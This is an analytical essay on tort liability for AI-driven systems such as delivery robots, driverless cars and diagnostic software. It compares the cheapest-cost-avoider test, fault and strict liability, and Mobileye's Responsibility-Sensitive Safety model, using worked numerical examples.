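Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that courts decide only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. That party would bear the loss whether or not it had been careless, so the court would not have to calculate whether a precaution was worth its cost. They thought this would usually make the decision easier, because a judge can often tell who knew more about the risks and the alternatives without putting a price on either. When one party is better at comparing and another at acting, the court has to weigh the two advantages against each other.

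Calabresi's book defined the cheapest cost avoider through a thought experiment about bribes. If a court made an arbitrary stranger pay for every injury the delivery robots cause, the cheapest cost avoider would be whoever the stranger would gain most by paying to behave differently. Paying cyclists to keep back would mean finding and persuading thousands of them, while a single deal with the robotics company could change every robot.

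The ability to act matters as much as knowledge. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagined a drug that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. The manufacturer can print an accurate warning, but it doesn't help a patient who has no other treatment and cannot tell who is susceptible. The manufacturer can look for a safer drug or a test that identifies the people at risk. If such a test goes on sale and good substitutes for the drug exist, the patient may become the better decision-maker.

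In *Neologisms Revisited*, Calabresi ranked four approaches by how much the authorities need to know to use them. Commands and prohibitions require the most knowledge, followed by fault, and then by choosing the party who can decide best. Putting the loss on whoever can best find that party requires the least.

Calabresi also argued that frequent findings of negligence are a sign that fault-based liability works badly. If people could weigh costs as the formula assumes, they would take every worthwhile precaution and no court would ever find them negligent. Calabresi conceded that this doesn't prove the alternatives work better, which is an empirical question. But it is a good reason to doubt that a cyclist or an engineer will make the calculation that a court makes years later.

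### Comparing precautions one by one

To apply the test to a chain, we list what each party could have done. The table lists these options for the delivery robots, where hard stops cause $20 of expected harm per robot per year. The figures are invented, and each row is for the case where no other party takes extra precautions.

| Party and precaution | Cost per robot per year | Harm prevented | What the party can know beforehand |
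|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: two rounds of tuning | $8 | $15 | Every hard stop by all 5,000 robots |
| Grocery chain: fit a brake light | $6 | $8 | Complaints and accidents involving its own forty robots |
| Grocery chain: avoid shared paths | $60 | $18 | Which routes are busy |
| Shop assistant: hold orders until paths are quiet | $30 | $5 | The address and the time of day |
| Cyclists: leave extra room behind robots | $12 | $10 | That a robot may stop, but not when |
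| Pedestrians: keep away from robots | $25 | $4 | Almost nothing until a cyclist swerves |

The cyclists' row covers only the extra room that robots make necessary, beyond the ordinary safe gap.

Four of the six precautions cost more than the harm they prevent. The other two, the tuning and the brake light, each pass the Hand formula on their own, but they partly prevent the same injuries. Tuning alone costs $8 and leaves $5 of harm, a total of $13. The light alone costs $6 and leaves $12, a total of $18. If the light prevents the same 40% of whatever harm remains after tuning, the two together cost $14 and leave $3, a total of $17. The total is therefore lowest when the developer tunes the software and the chain spends nothing.

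A court that looked at each party separately could miss this. If the chain had already fitted the light, tuning would still prevent $9 of harm for $8, so both parties would appear to have done what they should.

The developer can prevent the harm most cheaply here because one software change reaches every robot. The two rounds cost $40,000 however many robots there are, which is $8 per robot for a fleet of 5,000 but $1,000 per robot for a fleet of forty. On these figures, the brake light is the best choice for any fleet smaller than 2,500. Calabresi and Hirschoff similarly point out that a $100 safety device that prevents ten equal accidents costs only $10 per accident.

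The care the law expects from a developer should therefore rise as its product spreads. With a million robots, a round of tuning would cost two cents per robot, and nine rounds would be worth paying for if each still halved the risk at the same price. That assumption is optimistic. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that further gains in an AI system's accuracy take drastically more data and time, until the cost is out of proportion to the benefit, so even a developer with a large fleet should stop at some point.

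The pedestrian with the broken wrist could sue without working any of this out first. If both the maker and the user of a product were better placed than an injured bystander, Calabresi and Hirschoff would generally let the bystander recover from either. Whichever of them paid could then claim the money from the cheapest cost avoider. A warning from the developer to the grocery chain would not normally defeat the pedestrian's claim against the developer.

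### When the nearest person is the right choice

Suppose the shop assistant leaves a tall parcel sticking out in front of the robot's sensor, and the robot keeps braking for it. Moving the parcel takes five seconds, which costs about three cents at a wage of $20 an hour. If one such trip in 10,000 ends in a $20,000 injury, the expected harm per trip is $2, about seventy times the cost of moving the parcel. The assistant can see the problem and fix it, while the developer would have to foresee every way of loading a robot. Calabresi and Hirschoff reached the same conclusion about someone who rides a lawnmower along a sidewalk. The rider may have an excellent reason, and is better placed than the manufacturer to decide whether that reason justifies the risk.

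This holds only while the mistake is unusual, because the person who could most cheaply have prevented one accident is sometimes the wrong person to rely on when the same accident keeps happening. If assistants in every shop block the sensor several times a week, the developer can see the pattern in its records and could reshape the lid or make the robot refuse to leave. Calabresi and Hirschoff discussed a worker who uses a machine carelessly. The employer may still be the better decision-maker, because it knows how often workers are careless and can compare the machine with one that is harder to misuse.

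### When the best result needs two parties

Some precautions work only if another party takes one too. For example, a hospital might use software that reads 10,000 scans a year and misses 20 serious illnesses. Each miss costs $100,000, for a total of $2 million. Doctors could catch all 20 by rereading every scan at $100 each, which would cost $1 million.

For $100,000 a year, the developer could instead make the software flag the 500 scans with the least certain results. Suppose these include 16 of the 20 misses. Doctors could reread the flagged scans for $50,000. Including the cost of the four remaining misses, the total would be $550,000, little more than half the cost of rereading everything. If the doctors ignored the flags, the developer's money would be wasted. If they reread 500 random scans without the flags, they would catch one miss on average.

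Naming either party as the single cheapest cost avoider would be a mistake here, because the developer knows which scans are doubtful and the doctors can reread them. A general warning that the software may err on any scan would not be enough, since it would not help the doctors choose which scans to reread. Calabresi and Hirschoff criticized courts for a similar error in drug cases, where judges tended to assume that a doctor who had been warned was automatically better placed than the manufacturer to prevent the harm.

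### Segal's alternative

Segal (2026) argues in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* that, with AI, being close to an accident no longer means being able to prevent it. The physician, driver or loan officer nearest to the harm often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over the risks that led to the harm, which come from earlier choices by developers, platforms and deployers. Segal would put liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best able to observe, evaluate and manage a system's risks across everyone it affects. Signs of such a party include control over the training data, model design and monitoring tools, and the ability to see how often things go wrong across a whole population.

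The delivery robots fit this description well. Each injury looks like a cyclist's mistake, and only a company that sees all five injuries in a year, along with thousands of harmless hard stops, can tell that the braking is at fault. The Bay Bridge pile-up, where traffic citations could go only to drivers, also partly supports Segal's complaint about misplaced blame. But the law doesn't always hold the last human in the chain responsible. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline liable and did not blame the customer for trusting the chatbot.

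The idea of the cheapest cost avoider may not be obsolete. Segal builds on Calabresi and Hirschoff's "best decisionmaker" test and treats it as a step beyond the older idea, but Calabresi used both terms for the same party. Calabresi and Hirschoff's article already covered the employer who understands workers' carelessness better than the workers do, and the doctor who cannot make use of a warning. They also insisted that courts look realistically at what people know and can change. A judge who took that advice would not choose a driver with no control over the software just because the driver was closest.

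Herbosch also sees less need for a new concept and argues that AI is, for the most part, economically similar to other products. In this account, the main difficulties are that some systems are complex and that many of their benefits go to people who do not pay for them, and both are familiar from other fields. Herbosch finds that developers and deployers are typically best placed to weigh an AI's costs and benefits when victims did not choose to deal with it, which is close to Segal's conclusion. *Automatorts* (Talley 2019) gives some support to the view that there is less need for a new concept. In its mathematical model of accidents between human and algorithmic drivers, several familiar negligence-based rules could handle the mix of drivers.

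In practice, Segal and Herbosch disagree about liability further down the chain. Segal would concentrate it on one governor, whereas Herbosch would have developers and deployers share it, with the deployer's duty of care growing as it learns more about the system's limits. Shared liability suits the hospital example better, because the flags work only if the doctors act on them. Segal's signs would also point to the robotics company when a shop assistant blocks a sensor, simply because the company controls the software. The signs are most useful as a list of evidence for a court to look for when applying the older test.

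The test still applies to an opaque system, even if the developer doesn't know what the system will do next, because the test compares the parties with each other. Calabresi and Hirschoff would place liability on a drug manufacturer that has little idea how to make its product safer, if it is better placed than the patients to find out.

### Guarding against the unexpected

Unpredictable behavior makes precautions more burdensome for everyone nearby. A cyclist who sees a child run toward the path can slow down for that child and ride normally the rest of the time. A robot that brakes for something behind a hedge gives no such cue, so the cyclist has to keep extra distance from every robot on every ride. If the developer added a warning light that came on two seconds before a hard stop, cyclists could slow down only when they needed to, which would make them much cheaper cost avoiders.

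People may adapt as such systems become familiar, but they would learn slowly from their own experience. If a robot makes one unexplained hard stop every 50 hours, a commuter who spends one minute a day riding behind robots would see one about every eight years. Forty robots that each run ten hours a day would make eight such stops daily, and the developer could record every one. People would learn faster from news reports and warnings than from their own experience.

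People also need to recognize the system before they can adapt to it. In one of Herbosch's examples, a partly automated car hits a cyclist who had no idea that the car contained AI. Driverless taxis with visible sensors are easier to spot, but a software update can change how a whole fleet brakes overnight, and habits people formed around the old version may no longer work. The Waymo crash counts are too small to show whether drivers in a city get better at driving behind these cars. Near-miss records from the first month of service could show this if they also included every change to the braking software.

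If people do learn, the cheapest cost avoider may change. Calabresi and Hirschoff thought that a baseball fan who chooses a seat without a protective screen can be better placed than the club to decide whether the view is worth the risk of a stray ball. A cyclist who knows how the robots behave is in a similar position on a wide path with room to overtake, but that knowledge is of little use on a narrow path with a robot every hundred yards.

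If every cyclist learned to leave extra room, injuries would fall, but the cyclists would lose time, which crash statistics don't include. At the table's figure of $12 per robot, the lost time for 5,000 robots would cost $60,000 a year and prevent $50,000 of harm. The developer could prevent $75,000 of harm for $40,000.

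## Why a fault rule can reward blamelessness over safety

On those figures, the robotics company should do the tuning. But if its robots' hard stops are lawful and courts always hold the cyclist responsible, the tuning costs the company $40,000 a year and saves it nothing. A company that only wanted to minimize its own costs would leave the braking as it is.

### Care that courts check and care that they don't

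After an accident, a court checks only some of the kinds of care a developer takes. Let x be the developer's yearly spending on care that courts check, and s its yearly spending on care that they don't. For a driverless car, x includes spending to make the car keep to the speed limit, signal and give way, while s includes spending to make its behavior easy for other people to predict. For software that reads medical scans, x might go toward making it accurate, and s toward showing doctors which results are doubtful.

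People nearby take care too, for example by leaving a longer gap, and y is what this costs them. The expected harm, H(x, s, y), falls when any of the three goes up. Society as a whole bears every one of these costs:

Social cost = x + s + y + H(x, s, y)

As in the marginal Hand formula, the total is lowest when the last dollar spent on each kind of care prevents one dollar of harm. The amounts at that point are x\*, s\* and y\*.

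Now suppose that courts apply a fault rule. They set the standard for x correctly, at x\*, and ignore s. The developer's own cost is then:

- x + s, if x is at least x\*
- x + s + H(x, s, y), if x is below x\*

A developer who meets the standard pays for no accidents, so any money spent on s, the unchecked kind of care, is a loss. The cheapest way to comply is to spend exactly x\* on the checked kind and nothing on s. Spending less than x\* would make the developer pay for the harm, which normally costs more than the amount saved. The developer is therefore never at fault, however large s\* may be. People nearby face a car that is harder to predict, and they may spend more on y than they would have needed to if the developer had spent s\*.

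The result changes if the developer pays a share q of the harm even when it has met the standard. Its cost is then x + s + q × H(x, s, y), and it will spend on s until the last dollar prevents 1/q dollars of harm. If q is 1, the developer spends the right amount. If q is 0.4, it stops once another dollar would prevent less than $2.50 of harm.

Courts can, however, take s into account. Negligence law does not let drivers assume that everyone else will behave perfectly, so a court could find it careless to brake hard with a truck ten feet behind if a gentler stop would have been enough. The court would need to know how close the truck was, what the software had detected in front and behind, and how quickly the car had to stop. A driverless car can record all of this, so its care may be easier to check than a human driver's. But if a presumption against the rear driver settles the claim, nobody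 has much reason to ask for the recording.

### Fifty crashes a year

Suppose that lawful hard braking by one company's driverless taxis leads to 50 crashes a year, which cost other people an average of $30,000 per crash, or $1.5 million in total. Changing the braking would cost the company $600,000 a year and prevent 30 of the crashes, saving $900,000, so society would be $300,000 better off. Whether the company makes the change depends on how much of the crash losses it pays.

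| Company's share of the losses | Its cost without the change | Its cost with the change | Does it make the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $600,000 | No |
| 40% | $600,000 | $840,000 | No |
| Two thirds | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Indifferent |
| 80% | $1,200,000 | $1,080,000 | Yes |
| 100% | $1,500,000 | $1,200,000 | Yes |

The change costs two thirds of the harm it prevents, so the company makes it only if its share is above two thirds. If a change with the same effect cost $90,000, a share just over 10% would be enough. Partial liability can therefore bring about changes that cost little relative to the harm they prevent, but not those whose cost is closer to that harm. How long a change lasts also matters. If the $600,000 were a single payment for software that worked for three years, the yearly cost would be $200,000, and a share of 40% would be more than enough.

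Fifty such crashes would be a lot for a fleet of Waymo's present size. At the rate Teoh and colleagues measured, a fleet driving four million miles a week would be rear-ended about 54 times a year from all causes. Fifty is more realistic for a fleet several times larger.

The company also loses money in crashes for which it owes nobody anything. Its cars need repairs and earn no fares in the meantime, and riders are sometimes injured. In the example, the company would make the change even with no liability if each crash cost it more than $20,000 ($600,000 divided by 30). A car with expensive sensors might well cost that much to repair, but when the driver behind is at fault, that driver's insurer normally pays. The company's remaining costs can still affect its decision, because if it paid 40% of other people's losses, or $12,000 per crash, it would need only another $8,000 per crash in costs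 of its own to make the change worthwhile.

Riders probably put more pressure on the company to reduce hard braking than repair bills do, because they feel every hard stop, not just the fifty that end in a crash. They are less likely to notice other unpredictable driving, such as hesitating at a junction in a way that confuses the driver opposite. Regulators can act without deciding who was at fault, though NHTSA would need records of hard stops and near misses as well as crash reports to see whether the braking was to blame. Reputation is a weaker check, since early news reports may carry the company's own account of a crash, as happened in Tempe. These pressures can work without a court observing the pattern, but riders, officials or reporters still have to notice it.

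A fault rule can even reward a change that increases total harm. Suppose more sensitive braking would prevent ten crashes a year for which the company is liable, but cause fifteen in which other drivers run into its cars. If each crash costs $30,000, the company saves $300,000 a year and other people lose $450,000. Waymo's overall crash rates give no sign of such a trade, but they cannot show whether a particular software update had this effect.

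The victims could argue that the unpredictable braking is itself a design defect. The risk-utility test suits this argument well, because an alternative design would prevent $900,000 of harm for $600,000. If courts made the company pay for the 30 avoidable crashes, it would adopt that design.

To reach that verdict, however, a court would have to learn how often the whole fleet brakes hard, how many of those stops had a good reason, and what the alternative software would have done each time, including whether it would have hit something. Few people with a $30,000 loss can pay for the expert evidence this requires. If it cost $200,000, no single victim would sue, although all fifty together could split it at $4,000 each.

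### Who bears the loss that remains

Economists knew of a version of this problem long before driverless cars. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much they do it, which economists call the activity level. In one of its examples, taxi drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under a negligence rule, the drivers take due care and owe nothing for the accidents that still happen. Competition then pushes fares down to the cost of running the taxis, which doesn't include the pedestrians' losses.

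Suppose driving a mile carefully costs $2.00 and still causes 10 cents of expected harm to pedestrians. A passenger who values the mile at $2.05 will take the ride, although it costs society $2.10. Under strict liability, the fare would be $2.10 and the passenger would walk or stay home. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the same reasoning to carmakers and finds that a negligence rule does not limit the number of cars sold, even when judges and juries apply it accurately.

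This effect on fares is small for lawful hard braking. Even if a fleet as small as Waymo's caused all $1.5 million of harm in the example, the harm would come to less than one cent per mile. Few passengers would change their plans over a cent, so whether the company changes the braking matters more.

Shavell's general result is that whoever bears the residual loss, the harm that remains even when everyone takes due care, has a reason to limit their activity, while the other side does not. Under negligence, pedestrians bear this loss, so they consider how much to walk, but careful drivers drive too much. Under strict liability with a defense that the victim was careless, drivers drive the right amount, but careful pedestrians walk too much because they know drivers will compensate them.

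No liability rule based on the loss and on each side's care can lead both a driver and a pedestrian to choose the right level of activity. Let L be the expected loss each time they meet, and let D be what the driver pays on average. The driver will drive the right amount only if D equals L. The pedestrian bears the rest, L minus D, and will walk the right amount only if this also equals L, so D must be zero. Both conditions can hold only if the driver's payment goes to someone other than the pedestrian.

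The article's concluding comments extend the argument to care that courts don't check. The activity level causes trouble only because courts leave it out of the standard of care, and firms will also choose badly on anything else that courts leave out. Shavell's example is a company's research into safer technology. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, adds the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Courts leave out such things because they cannot observe them or cannot work out the right amount.

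Predictability could be easy or hard for a court to judge. A court can see that a car stopped suddenly on one occasion, but it is much harder to say how predictable a whole fleet ought to be.

Dari Mattiacci's *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level* defines "care" as the precautions that a negligence inquiry covers and "activity level" as all the others. In one example, a man cycling home from work can take either a long, safe path or a short, dangerous highway. Taking the highway could count as careless cycling or as too much highway cycling, depending only on whether a court would examine the choice. Dari Mattiacci concludes that the residual loss should fall on the party whose precautions make more difference to the harm and are harder for a court to verify.

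By that test, the developer should bear the loss from hard braking. On the earlier figures, its tuning prevents more harm than cyclists could by leaving more room. The tuning is also harder to verify, because judging it takes data from the whole fleet, while a single recording can show how closely someone was following. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) similarly argue in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that only the developer may be able to judge a particular algorithm's benefits and risks accurately.

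Defenders of fault rules have a good answer in Shavell's own work. If courts set the right standard for everyone, each party will take the right care because it expects the others to do the same. The 2005 survey points out that this works for many kinds of care at once, as long as courts can observe each. The developer would then spend s\* and drivers would keep the right distance.

For this to work, courts have to observe s and know how harm depends on every kind of care, which is the whole function H(x, s, y). They need some of that knowledge under strict liability too, since a defense based on the victim's carelessness requires a standard of care for the victim. But a standard for following distance is much easier to set and check than one for predictability.

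Even perfect safety standards would not control how much people engage in a risky activity. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers roads on which every car drives itself. Two cars collide, and each owner loses $25,000. Both manufacturers have met the correct safety standard, so neither pays anything. Each owner therefore counts only $25,000 of the accident's $50,000 cost and travels too much.

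*Loss-sharing between Nonnegligent Parties* (Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi, 2014) and *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) explore whether the parties could share the residual loss when none of them was careless. The braking example shows the main limitation of this idea. If the developer and the drivers behind each bear half the loss, each has a reason to take only those precautions that prevent losses of more than twice their cost, which the $600,000 change does not. Sharing works better when both sides have very cheap precautions available, because bearing half the loss then gives each side enough reason to take them.

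### Roads shared by human and automated drivers

In Talley's model, familiar negligence-based rules could handle a mix of human and algorithmic drivers. The model rests on a different view of care by a driverless car. Human drivers decide how careful to be from moment to moment, while software carries out decisions that engineers made long before. Talley therefore considers it almost meaningless to ask whether the software took due care just before a crash, so a court can only judge how much care went into the design.

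The model divides encounters on the road into many types of situation. The developer chooses what share of these types the software can handle, and each increase costs more than the last. The car avoids accidents at no further cost in situations it can handle, but in all others it behaves erratically and does nothing to prevent an accident, so the person nearby has to take all the care. A lawful hard stop that ends in a rear-end crash would count as a situation the car could not handle, even if the software did what its engineers intended.

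Without liability, the developer spends nothing on design. Under strict liability with no defense, people nearby take no care and the developer overspends to make up for it. Either a negligence rule applied to the design or strict liability with a defense that the victim was careless can lead both sides to take the right amount of care. But courts may need to award more than the usual damages, because a developer can sometimes save money by missing the standard on purpose.

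Suppose the software can handle every type of situation but one, and adding that one would cost $100. Without it, people nearby would spend $70 on precautions and still suffer $50 of expected harm. The developer should spend the $100, because it would save $120. But if the developer refuses and a court finds it negligent, it pays only for the $50 of harm, because ordinary damages do not cover what people spent on precautions. Talley proposes adding the cost of those precautions to the damages, so that the developer expects to pay $120.

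This is a mathematical version of the argument for correct standards, and it is hard for courts to apply. They have to establish which type of situation led to the crash, which types the software could handle, and which it should have been able to handle. Talley's paper is also a preliminary draft. It leaves out activity levels and cars with a human monitor, both of which Talley lists as possible extensions.

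Talley also expects people to take advantage of cautious machines. A pedestrian who recognizes a driverless car may step out in front of it and trust it to stop. In the model, this is sometimes good. If the car can handle the situation, the pedestrian's care would only duplicate the software's, and being spared that effort is one of the technology's benefits. If the car can't, the pedestrian usually needs to be more careful than with a human driver.

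Driverless cars may be so good at stopping for pedestrians that drivers mistakenly feel safe following them closely. This is dangerous because a car in front can do little to keep the car behind from hitting it.

In *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Di, Chen and Talley (2019) tested part of this idea in a computer simulation. A manufacturer first decides how good its cars' sensors will be, and human drivers then decide how attentive to be. If both sides take too little care, they divide the cost of a crash according to how far each fell short of the standard.

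In the main version, human drivers took less care around automated cars than around each other. Their care fell further as automated cars became more common, until they reached about 70% of traffic. Over the same range, the manufacturer kept improving its sensors, and human drivers relied on the improvement. Crashes still became less frequent overall, so human carelessness offset only part of the safety gain.

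Another version of the model gave automated cars their own lanes. The manufacturer no longer had to worry about human drivers and chose worse sensors. When automated cars made up less than about 60% of traffic, the total crash rate was higher than on mixed roads. In this model, having to pay for some crashes with human drivers was an important reason for the manufacturer to take care.

The directions of these effects are more informative than their sizes. The researchers chose many of the numbers themselves, partly to ensure the game had a single solution, and assumed that automated cars could take the same care as humans at lower cost. They also seem to have made an error when matching the model to real driving, dividing 69 crashes by 8,295 incidents and reporting 0.08 instead of about 0.008. Because the model represents each car's care as a single level, it can show people exploiting cautious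 cars but not a developer neglecting the kind of care that courts overlook.

Di and colleagues also cite two earlier papers with similar results. In one, by Chatterjee and Davis, drivers leave shorter gaps and react more slowly as the share of automated cars rises. In the other, by Millard-Ball, pedestrians cross recklessly because they expect automated cars to stop. If drivers do follow automated cars more closely, hard braking becomes more dangerous just as the law becomes more likely to blame the driver behind.

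Making developers pay a larger share of losses may also have a drawback. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) uses a model fitted to the American car market, in which a single company decides how much to invest in safety, when to launch a driverless car and what to charge for it. In the model, strict liability for part of the losses made the cars safer in the long run, but it reduced early investment in safety and slowed the cars' spread. A negligence rule encouraged early investment without making the cars less safe later. *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2024) added human-driven cars to this kind of model and let demand for each type of car vary.

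If driverless cars prevent as many injuries as Waymo's record suggests, delaying them does serious harm, which is a good reason not to assume that more liability is always better. But a negligence rule can encourage only the investments that its standard covers. If courts never consider how predictable a car is, the rule gives a developer no reason to work on predictability at any stage.

A design standard like Talley's would have to specify which situations a car must handle and what it should do in them. Judges are poorly placed to write one and may look to engineers for help. Engineers have already proposed at least one formal standard, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but it is also based on fault.

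## A driving rule built on blame: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for how a driverless car should behave around other road users. It comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology then owned by Intel. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from the duty of care in tort law and try to turn it into equations that a car's software can follow. They aim for a car that never helps cause an accident, though it may still be involved in one.

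"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. On a busy highway with vehicles on every side, a car can do nothing to prevent a crash if one of them swerves into it. It could avoid such positions only by staying in the parking lot.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that anyone can prove a car safe by counting accidents. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the paper assumes that the public will want machines to be a thousand times better. Testing for that would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and would have to start again after any change to the software. At Waymo's present four million miles a week, driving that far would take about 140 years. The argument is strong for deaths but weaker for ordinary collisions, which are common enough that Teoh and colleagues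 could measure a clear difference over 50 million miles.

The model is built on five rules that any driving instructor would recognize:

1. Do not hit the vehicle in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way if someone else fails to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

For each kind of encounter, the model defines when a situation is dangerous and how each party should then respond. If two cars collide, whichever failed to respond properly is responsible.

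### The safe following distance

For the first rule, the model works out how much room the car behind needs in the worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes only as hard as the model requires. The smallest safe gap is:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_max)

- d is the gap between the two cars, and a negative result counts as zero
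- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_min is the least that the rear car must brake afterwards
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term, the front car's braking distance, is subtracted because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

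Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) and the follower is 40 m behind. It takes one second to react, without accelerating, and then brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 70 m to stop. Regulators have set b_max at 8 m/s², which is very hard braking.

| Leader's braking | Leader stops in | Gap the follower needs | Result with a 40 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 20 m | Follower stops with 20 m to spare |
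| 6.7 m/s² | 30 m | 40 m | Follower only just stops in time |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 45 m | Follower hits the leader at 6.3 m/s (14 mph) |

The leader is blameless in every row because it never brakes harder than b_max. The follower is at fault for leaving less than 45 m. Yet 40 m at this speed is a two-second gap, and Mobileye describes the two-second rule as an intuitive way for human drivers to keep a safe distance.

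The reason for the leader's hardest stop determines whether it was good driving, but the following-distance rule applies in the same way regardless. If a pedestrian was 27 m ahead when the leader began to brake, only a very hard stop would have prevented a collision. If the pedestrian was 60 m ahead, the leader could have braked at 4 m/s² and nobody would have been hurt.

### What the front car owes the car behind

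In the basic version of the model, the front car's only duty to a car following too closely is not to brake harder than b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that they did not also require the front car to speed up for a car approaching fast from behind because this could conflict with its duty to brake for a car ahead. Their method works out the proper response to each nearby vehicle separately and then applies the strictest limit. If duties could conflict, the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof.

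That is a sound engineering reason, but it has nothing to do with who could prevent the crash most cheaply. A duty to brake no harder than the hazard requires would not create the same conflict, because the hazard ahead would always take priority. It would, however, leave the car less margin if its sensors misjudged the distance to a pedestrian.

As formally defined, the duty to avoid a crash when possible may require the leader to change lanes if the next lane is free, but it never requires gentler braking. The plain-English rule appears to require braking at 4 m/s² if that would spare both the pedestrian and the driver behind. The formal duty is narrower because it begins only once the other driver has failed to respond properly, and the car must plan its escape on the assumption that the other vehicle will continue as it is. The leader therefore has to predict that a follower who has not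 yet braked will continue at 20 m/s. Gentler braking doesn't avoid that predicted crash, but changing lanes might.

A company can still make its cars brake more gently than the model demands. But if courts used RSS as their standard of care, they would not check whether it had done so, and a fault rule would not reward this care.

### Mobileye's answer to the charge of avoiding blame

The model attracted this criticism almost at once. Shashua (2017), Mobileye's chief executive and one of the RSS paper's three authors, replied in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* that critics were mistaken to think RSS was designed to make manufacturers immune to liability. He wrote that human judgment includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame".

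RSS demands more than obedience to traffic law. If a car has a green light but another vehicle has run the red and is blocking the junction, the car would be at fault under RSS for driving into that vehicle. RSS also allows the car to break a traffic law to avoid a collision, for example by crossing a solid line. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* likewise argues that programming a car to follow the letter of the law does not ensure low risk. These requirements add to the traffic code, though perhaps not to negligence law, which already expects drivers to allow for other people's obvious mistakes.

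The model does not allow a car to cause a minor crash to avoid a serious one. Shashua argues that a car cannot reliably judge which crash would be worse, since there may be a baby in the back seat of the car it chooses to hit. Society could decide to allow such choices by adding what Shashua calls "blame transitivity", which Mobileye left out. This rule would make whoever started a chain of events responsible for all of it, so a car that swerved away from a reckless driver and clipped a cyclist would not be responsible for the cyclist's injuries.

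Shashua challenged critics to find an accident in which RSS assigns blame differently from common sense. Mobileye had found none in a federal study of six million crashes, grouped into 37 scenarios that covered 99.4% of them. That is good evidence that RSS assigns blame sensibly, but it doesn't show whether RSS prevents avoidable crashes. In the worked example, common sense may well also blame the follower, even though a softer stop would have prevented the crash. Shashua's forecast that safety could improve a thousandfold is limited in the same way, because it covers only collisions that the automated car causes.

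### When people misread the car

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves describe the danger of unexpected driving when they argue against relying on simulators. Suppose a simulator accurately predicts the accident rate of one version of a car's software. A new version then has a one in 100 million chance of performing a "weird action" that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The simulator may well fail to predict these accidents, because it doesn't model how people react to that action.

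The point is correct, and it applies to RSS too. A proof that a car always responds properly does not show how often people misread it. If the weird action breaks none of the five rules, whoever was confused is responsible for the resulting crash, and the car still counts as never having caused an accident. The paper rejects overly defensive driving partly because it would confuse other drivers. That concern guides the choice of rules and settings, but none of the rules limits how confusing a car may be.

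The best reply is that confusion should not matter if everyone keeps a safe distance. The paper proves that no collisions happen if all road users respond properly and stay within the model's assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to confirm this for the following-distance rule.

Real drivers do not always keep a safe distance. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) compared recordings of German and Chinese traffic with a safe distance based on a one-second reaction time. The German drivers were too close about 8% of the time, although many of them would still have stopped in time if the car ahead had braked hard, because the formula assumes the worst case. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left the vehicle behind with too little room.

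*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) also considers it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow the rules exactly, but finds the model useful for defining each party's responsibility after an accident. Both judgments are fair, because the proof shows who departed from the rules but prevents crashes only to the extent that people follow them.

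### Choosing the numbers

Who is to blame depends on the model's settings. In the worked example, if regulators had set b_max at 6 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap would be just under 37 m. The follower at 40 m would then be driving properly, and a leader that braked at 8 m/s² would be at fault for the same collision.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values. A high b_max covers more of what drivers might do but forces cars to leave very large gaps. If b_max were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if standing still. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the settings as a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness. Mobileye suggests that one country might require longer gaps while another might prefer cars that fit in with traffic.

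Response time matters just as much. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, from its RSS software documentation, gives about two seconds as a common-sense value for human drivers and calls all its settings "only suggestions". With a two-second response, the follower in the example would need 65 m to be safe behind a leader braking at 8 m/s², but only 40 m behind one braking at 4 m/s². A driver who takes two seconds to respond and leaves a two-second gap is therefore safe only if the leader brakes at the gentler rate.

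The most detailed technical criticism came from a joint project to test and improve the model, and one of its authors worked at Intel. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out that a following car cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake, since its owner may have fitted better brakes or tires. The following car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Hills, bends and ice also change stopping distances, and sensors make errors, so a mathematical proof of safety cannot fully guarantee safety on the road.

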